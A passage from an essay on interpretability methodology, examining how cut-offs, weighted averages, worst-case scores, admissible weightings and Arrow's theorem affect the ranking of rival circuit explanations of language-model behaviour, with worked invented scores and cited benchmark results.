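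In unmodified models the problem looked rarer. At most 0.8% of successful interventions in GPT-2 and Pythia showed signs of depending on unusual activity in individual neurons, but in one set of interventions on Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did. These figures could be too low, because the test often misses pathways in which every neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual.

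Woodward's definition requires an intervention to affect the outcome only through the variable that we set, but the resulting state need not be realistic. A dormant pathway violates the requirement in the same way as the hose, whereas unusual activity that later layers ignore doesn't. Liu and Chen's results also suggest that distance from normal activity is the wrong test. On the pronoun task, successes that relied on planted pathways tended to be closer to normal activity than other successes, by two common measures.

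If we count only states that occur in normal use, we have to leave out most zero ablations and perhaps many swaps. Resampling doesn't automatically qualify either, because activity that is normal on one prompt can be abnormal when combined with the rest of the activity on another. The ranges then get smaller, and some pairs that looked incomparable will become nested. If we count every state we can create, ranges can be wider, but there are also more states in which one explanation holds and the other fails, so we should expect fewer nested pairs.

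Grant and colleagues think that whether unusual activity is harmful depends on the claim. Someone who says that a circuit is how GPT-2 small normally chooses the name can ignore states that the model never normally enters, but someone who wants to disable the behaviour by removing heads can't, because removing them may put the model in such a state.

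## When a weighting of test conditions can be defended

Once researchers have agreed on a list of tests, they can score two circuits on all of them. If each circuit does better on some of the tests, which one ranks higher depends on how much weight the researchers give each test.

### How the cut-off changes the result

Circuits A and B are supposed to explain the same behaviour of the same model. P and Q are two families of prompts. These are the circuits' invented faithfulness scores, where 1 means that a circuit matches the whole model:

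| Circuit | P, mean ablation | P, resample ablation | Q, mean ablation | Q, resample ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

To compare the circuits' ranges, we first have to decide how high a score must be before we say that a circuit's claim holds.

| Cut-off | A holds in | B holds in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | both P conditions | no condition | A's range contains B's |
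| 0.8 | both P conditions | P and Q under mean ablation | neither contains the other |
| 0.7 | both P conditions | all four conditions | B's range contains A's |

So the same scores can support any of three verdicts. The first is slightly odd, because circuit B doesn't hold anywhere at 0.9. On the range account, B then doesn't explain the behaviour at all, so it can't be ranked as an explanation.

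Sometimes the intended use determines the cut-off. An engineer who can tolerate at most a 10% loss should use 0.9. Another option is to compare each circuit with the one found on the prompts being tested, as Rai and colleagues did. If A was found on P and B on Q, then B scores 15 points below A on P, and A scores 25 to 30 points below B on Q. Both gaps exceed a noise floor of about five points, so each circuit fails on the other's prompts and neither ranks above the other.

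### Weighting the prompts

We could avoid the cut-off by averaging the scores. Let $w$ be the weight on P, and split it equally between the two ablations. Q gets the rest, split in the same way. The averages are

$$A = 0.925w + 0.5(1-w) \qquad\text{and}\qquad B = 0.775w + 0.775(1-w) = 0.775$$

A leads only if $w$ is more than $0.275/0.425$, or about 0.65. If P and Q count equally, B leads by 0.775 to 0.71.

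The weights on the ablations matter much less. A needs more than 62.5% of the weight on P if only mean ablation counts, and more than 66.7% if only resampling counts. So someone who gives P 70% of the weight doesn't have to defend any particular split between the ablations, as long as both test the same claim.

Averaging does not really get rid of the cut-off, though. If all scores are between 0 and 1, a circuit's average score is the same as the average size of its range over every possible cut-off:

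$$\sum_i w_i s_i = \int_0^1 m(c)\,dc$$

Here $s_i$ is the score in condition $i$, $w_i$ is that condition's weight, and $m(c)$ is the total weight of the conditions with a score of at least $c$. A circuit therefore gets credit for scoring 0.4 instead of 0.2, though few people would say its claim holds at either score. If we count only cut-offs from 0.7 to 1 and give the four conditions equal weight, the average of $m(c)$ is 0.375 for A and 0.25 for B, so A leads. B's lead on the ordinary average depends on how badly A fails on Q, not just on whether it fails.

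### Rankings that all admissible weightings support

There is a middle way between choosing one weighting and refusing to use any. We can exclude the weightings that we have good reason to reject, and rank two circuits only if all the remaining ones agree. Call these the admissible weightings. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two circuits' scores, A ranks above B when

$$\sum_i w_i(a_i - b_i) \geq 0$$

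for every admissible weighting, with a strict inequality for at least one of them.

Suppose we can show that P should get between 0.7 and 0.9 of the weight. A leads by 0.02 at 0.7 and by 0.11 at 0.9. The difference changes linearly with the weight, so A leads throughout the range and ranks above B. If we can show only that P should get between 0.5 and 0.8, the pair stays unranked, because B leads by 0.06 at 0.5 and A leads by 0.07 at 0.8.

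The economist Amartya Sen developed this idea in 1970, in his work on partial comparability, to compare welfare between people. One of his examples is Nero, who enjoyed playing his fiddle while Rome burned. If we can't compare different people's welfare at all, we can't say that the Romans' total welfare fell, because we could give Nero's pleasure as much weight as we liked. But we can say it fell if it did so for every weight we consider reasonable, even if we can't settle on an exact one.

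If every weighting is admissible, A ranks above B only if A does at least as well in every condition and better in at least one. This is the containment result with scores in place of "holds" and "fails". As we exclude more weightings, we can rank more pairs, and an existing ranking never reverses, though it could become a tie.

This still requires us to decide which weightings are admissible, but it is easier to show that P should get most of the weight than to show that it should get exactly 0.72. A more awkward problem is that a single admissible weighting can block a ranking. If P's admissible weight runs from 0.64 to 0.9, the pair is unranked even though A leads across almost all of that range. We could instead ask what share of the admissible weightings favour A, but then we would have to decide how much each weighting counts.

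In *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front*, Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2024) apply a similar rule to classifiers judged by several metrics, such as accuracy and speed. They argue that choosing by a weighted sum is dubious unless we can fully justify the weights. But they think it is too conservative to rank one classifier above another only when it is at least as good on every metric and dataset. Under their rule, one classifier ranks above another if its expected utility is at least as high for every utility function that fits what we know about the metrics, and higher for at least one.

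In one example, a classifier has accuracies of 0.75, 0.85, 0.91 and 0.96 on four datasets, and another has 0.99, 0.91, 0.85 and 0.75. Their speeds are the same on each dataset. Each is more accurate on two datasets, so neither is better on all four. But if the datasets are equally likely draws from one population, it doesn't matter which dataset produced which score. The two sets of accuracies can then be sorted and compared, and the second classifier ranks higher because its highest accuracy is 0.99 rather than 0.96 and the other three are the same.

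This method avoids weights between metrics but relies on weights between datasets. If the fourth dataset represented most of the cases we cared about, the first classifier would be better. For circuits, prompts are like datasets, so the method doesn't determine how much P should count.

Weights can also be hidden inside a metric. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues, 2025) compares human writing with five ways of generating text, using a method chosen to avoid arbitrary weights. It uses ratings from two people and one automatic score, but that score is itself a weighted combination of coherence, diversity and how predictable the text is.

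### Judging circuits by their worst case

Worst-case scoring seems to need no weights. A's lowest score is 0.40 and B's is 0.70, so B leads. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) contrasts this egalitarian approach, which looks only at the worst result, with the utilitarian approach, which adds the results up. The choice between them depends partly on whether doing well on one task can make up for doing badly on another. There is some reason to doubt that it can for circuits, since being accurate on P doesn't help A explain what the model does on Q.

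uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the worst cases of three published circuits. For each circuit they combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 others that supplied the replacement activity, which gave a million pairs. They then measured how far the circuit's output probabilities were from the model's, with 0 meaning no difference.

| Circuit | Average | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
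|---|---|---|---|
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

The worst pairs for the indirect object circuit often involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. Parts of the model outside the circuit may become active in romantic contexts. An average over all prompts would largely hide this, so it seems worth reporting the worst cases whatever weighting we use.

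Ranking circuits by their worst-case scores is riskier. The dataset for the indirect object task contained only eight objects, and a ninth might have produced a lower score. Suppose we add a third family of prompts to the invented example, and A scores 0.35 on it while B scores 0.30. A now has the better worst case, even if B had the better one on P and Q.

The worst case may also reflect the test more than the circuit. In the worst pairs for the later-year circuit, the original prompt had a late starting year such as 94, which leaves few valid answers, and the replacement activity came from a prompt about the year 01, for which nearly any answer is valid. Even in the ten worst pairs, the circuit's most likely answer matched the model's.

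A high percentile is less sensitive to a single odd prompt and easier to estimate. With 1,049 independent samples, the 99.5th percentile of the sample has a 95% chance of being at least as high as the true 99th percentile. But a percentile depends on how often each kind of prompt occurs, so using one still requires a weighting. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso drew each name, place and object with equal probability.

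Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, combine the two approaches. To measure how well a simple causal model approximates a detailed one, they start with the largest error over all interventions. This measure can be unreasonably strict. For example, someone could bring a room's average temperature to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but we don't usually consider a simple model of the room worse for leaving out that possibility.

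They therefore add a probability for each detailed way of carrying out an intervention. Leaving out background conditions, over which they also average, the measure is

$$\max_y \sum_x p(x \mid y)\,e(x,y)$$

Here $y$ is a setting in the simple model, such as 70°F, $x$ is a detailed way of producing it, and $e(x,y)$ is the simple model's error. Suppose the error is 0.1 degrees when the heat spreads evenly and 30 degrees when one corner is superheated. If the superheated case has a probability of one in a thousand, the expected error is about 0.13 degrees, compared with a maximum of 30.

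This weighting has a good defence because the probabilities come from knowledge of the heater. If the heater has a fan, the heat will probably spread evenly, whichever model that favours. But Beckers and colleagues take the worst case over the settings, so they don't have to decide whether 70°F matters more than 60°F. They also leave it to researchers to decide how much an error in each variable counts. We could treat circuits the same way by averaging over the conditions within each family of prompts and then taking the worse family. A would score 0.5 and B 0.775.

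### How benchmarks combine scores

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) has the most explicit procedure for combining circuit scores. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) designed the benchmark to compare methods for finding circuits, using four tasks and four language models. They fix the prompts that supply the replacement activity, because changing them would partly change the task.

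For each method, Mueller and colleagues find circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and plot faithfulness against size. One score is the area under the curve, which rewards parts that improve performance. The other is the area between the curve and 1, which measures how closely the circuits match the model, including its mistakes. They keep both because researchers have both goals, which is better than averaging the scores without saying what the average is for. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a later competition that also scored circuits by the area under this curve.

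An area is a weighted average over circuit sizes. With the ten sizes used, circuits that keep at least 20% of the connections get about 85% of the weight, and circuits that keep 5% or less get about 7%. If we plotted size on a logarithmic scale, so that going from 1% to 2% counted as much as going from 10% to 20%, the small circuits would get about 62%. The choice of scale changes the weights, as it does with the height and speed of a falling ball. The logarithmic scale seems easier to defend, because people look for circuits to understand a model, and a circuit with half of the model's connections doesn't help much with that.

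A quarter of the weight also goes to the circuit that contains every connection, which is the whole model and so always matches itself. This is presumably why even random circuits scored about 0.7 on the distance from 1, rather than the 1 they would score if they recovered nothing at any size.

Mueller and colleagues report results separately for each task and model, but they also name the method that does best on average. That method estimates each connection's importance by gradually changing the model's input. A close competitor gradually changes the activity inside the model instead. They report the distance measure, where lower is better, for both methods on 11 combinations of task and model. The input-based method did better on three, the activity-based method did better on four, and they tied on the other four.

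With equal weights, the winner's average distance was 0.068 and its rival's was 0.095. That lead comes entirely from two sets of science questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B, and without them the rival would be slightly ahead. But the ranking reverses only if those two sets together get less than about 3% of the weight, and they get 18% under equal weights. So the result is quite robust to changes in how much the science questions count.

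Averaging also assumes that a difference of 0.1 means the same thing in every condition. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, point out that this may be false even when all scores are percentages, because some tasks are easier to improve on than others. They also show that irrelevant changes to a task can alter the overall ranking.

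For example, suppose one model scores 90% and 60% on two yes-or-no tasks, and another scores 80% and 66%. The first has the higher average, 75% against 73%. Then someone replaces half of the first task's answer key with random answers, and the scores on that task become 70% and 65%. The first model still does better on that task, but its average falls to 65%, below the second model's 65.5%. The random answers halved the gap on the first task, which has the same effect on the ranking as halving that task's weight.

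Zhang and Hardt tested 18 benchmarks and found that the more a benchmark's tasks differed in how they ranked models, the more changes of this sort could alter the final ranking. This is a problem for averaging over very different test conditions.

Faithfulness scores have a similar problem, because dividing a circuit's lead by the model's makes the same error count for more on prompts where the model's lead is small. In the tests of the indirect object circuit, GPT-2 small had a lead of 3.48 on the original prompts and 1.23 on the TripleIO prompts. A circuit whose lead was 1 lower than the model's would score 0.71 on the first and 0.19 on the second. So if we weight the two scores equally, an error of a given size counts almost three times as much on the TripleIO prompts.

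### Arrow's theorem and the choice of theories

If scores from different conditions aren't comparable, we could use only the order in which each condition ranks the circuits. But then we run into a famous result by the economist Kenneth Arrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* introduces it as a result about turning many people's preferences into one collective ordering. For circuits, the test conditions take the place of the people. If there are at least three circuits and at least two conditions, no procedure can do all of the following:

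- produce a complete and consistent ranking from any combination of rankings
- rank one circuit above another whenever every condition does
- avoid letting one condition always decide
- rank any two circuits using only how the conditions rank those two

Majority voting across metrics can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) compared three older language models on logic questions. GPT-4 was the most accurate, followed by Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Qwen1.5 was the fastest, followed by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 gave the shortest answers, followed by GPT-4 and Qwen1.5. So GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three metrics, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. The paper reports cycles like this in 51 of the benchmark's 57 subjects.

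Averaging the models' positions always produces a ranking, but it breaks the last condition. On history questions, Claude 3 Opus was third and GPT-3.5 was fifth out of 15 models. When Gordienko and colleagues added Llama 2, GPT-3.5 moved ahead of Claude 3 Opus, although neither model had changed.

Okasha (2011), in *Theory choice and social choice*, applies Arrow's theorem to the choice between scientific theories. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn had argued that scientists can reasonably weigh accuracy, simplicity and other virtues differently, so no single procedure for choosing a theory is the right one. If we treat each virtue as a voter, the theorem seems to lead to the worse conclusion that no acceptable procedure exists.

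One possible solution is to use more information than rankings contain. In *Theory choice and social choice*, Okasha borrows this strategy from Sen and argues that it can work for scientific theories, with consequences for Bayesian reasoning and statistical model selection. Jacob Stegenga argues in a reply with nearly the same title, *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, that Okasha's use of the strategy fails. Okasha later defended the analogy between theory choice and social choice against Stegenga and another critic.

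Circuits are an easier case than theories in that faithfulness has a meaningful 0 and 1 in every condition, while simplicity and accuracy have no obvious common unit. If we accept that this makes faithfulness scores comparable across conditions, a weighted average isn't subject to Arrow's theorem, because it uses the scores and not just the rankings. The TripleIO example is a reason to be careful about accepting that the scores are comparable.

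Another proposal needs less precise comparisons. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* suggests judging theories in shared terms. We might, for instance, call one theory's accuracy "good" and its simplicity "poor". A cut-off for faithfulness gives the simplest such language, with only the words "holds" and "fails". But as the first example showed, the ranking can depend on where we set the cut-off.

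We can also deny that the procedure must handle every possible combination of rankings. Gordienko and colleagues show that majority voting works without cycles if we can arrange the models along a line so that each metric ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it. They tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics, and for 1,426 of them such an arrangement was possible in all 57 subjects. It might also be possible for circuits if they ranged from specialists in P to specialists in Q. But majority voting weights the conditions equally by giving each one vote, and avoiding cycles doesn't justify equal weights.

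Other replies to Okasha use a weaker standard of rationality. Marcoci and Nguyen (2017), in *Scientific rationality by degrees*, argue that the threat depends on treating rationality as all or nothing. Bradley also thinks a more nuanced view of what rationality requires avoids the conclusion. *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading* (Boyer Kassem 2026) continues the debate.

The simplest reply is that comparing explanatory depth doesn't require a complete ranking. Suppose we rank one circuit above another only if it does at least as well in every condition and better in at least one. This rule satisfies all of Arrow's requirements except completeness, and it doesn't require us to compare scores across conditions. However, if one circuit does better in every condition but one, and worse in that one, the rule leaves the two unranked. Excluding some weightings lets us rank some of these pairs, but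 then we need to compare scores across conditions again. Arrow's theorem therefore doesn't rule out using weights, but it doesn't help us choose them either.

### Three ways to choose the weights

When we weight families of prompts equally, the result depends on how we divide the prompts. Suppose we split P into active and passive sentences, and each circuit scores the same on both halves as it did on P. If the three resulting families count equally, P gets two thirds of the weight. A then leads by 0.783 to 0.775, although we have learned nothing new about either circuit. Equal weights are reasonable if we have a reason to think the families matter equally, but listing them separately is not such a reason.

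Weighting by expected use is easier to defend. Suppose a company wants to predict how a model will answer its customers, and it finds that 160 of 200 randomly chosen messages resemble P and the other 40 resemble Q. The 95% confidence interval for P's share is roughly 0.74 to 0.85. A leads at every weight in this interval, so the company can rank A higher without choosing an exact weight. If it had checked only 20 messages and found that 16 resembled P, the interval would have been about 0.58 to 0.92, and the company could not have ranked the pair.

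This defence justifies calling A the better guide only to these customers' messages. The company's customers may change, and another company's may differ. The defence also gives no basis for weighting the ablations, since customers don't perform them. In this example the weighting of the ablations hardly matters, because the ranking reverses somewhere between 0.625 and 0.667 however we weight them.

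We might instead give more weight to conditions where errors would do more harm. If 80% of messages resemble P but an error on Q does four times as much harm, the two families count equally and B leads. B takes the lead once an error on Q does about 2.2 times as much harm as one on P. This is a sensible way to choose a circuit for a safety check, but it is harder to see why the harm from an error should make an explanation deeper, unless we already think depth depends on what somebody has to decide. The calculation also assumes that harm rises in proportion to the loss of faithfulness, but a small loss may not change the model's answer.

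To choose weights for different ablations, we could look for evidence in models whose mechanisms we already know. Geng and colleagues tested ten such models, all small. In two of them, scores based on zero ablation ranked the worse of two rival circuits higher about 70% of the time, compared with at most 3% for scores based on resampling. But the study also used resampling to determine which circuit was worse, so this result isn't an independent reason to give zero ablation little weight. It would be better to check each circuit's connections against the known mechanism. Mueller and colleagues do this for one model with a known circuit. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, one search method identified the circuit's connections similarly well whether the replacement values were averages (0.78), activity from other prompts (0.73) or values chosen to do as little harm as possible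 (0.77). This comparison didn't include zeros, and we would still need some reason to expect the same weights to suit a larger model.

A good defence of a weighting gives a reason that would still apply if the other circuit had ranked higher. Weighting by the number of customers' messages meets this standard, but splitting P after seeing the scores does not. This is easier to check if researchers fix the weights, or the range of admissible weights, before they score the circuits. They also need to state what the ranking is for.

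Researchers should also report the point at which the ranking reverses, so that people with other purposes can use the results. The company could report that A is the better guide to its customers' messages, and that B would be better if P's share fell below about 0.65. A second company that found a share of 0.4 could choose B without running the tests again. When there are many conditions, there may be no single point of reversal, but researchers can publish the score for each condition and let readers apply their own weights.
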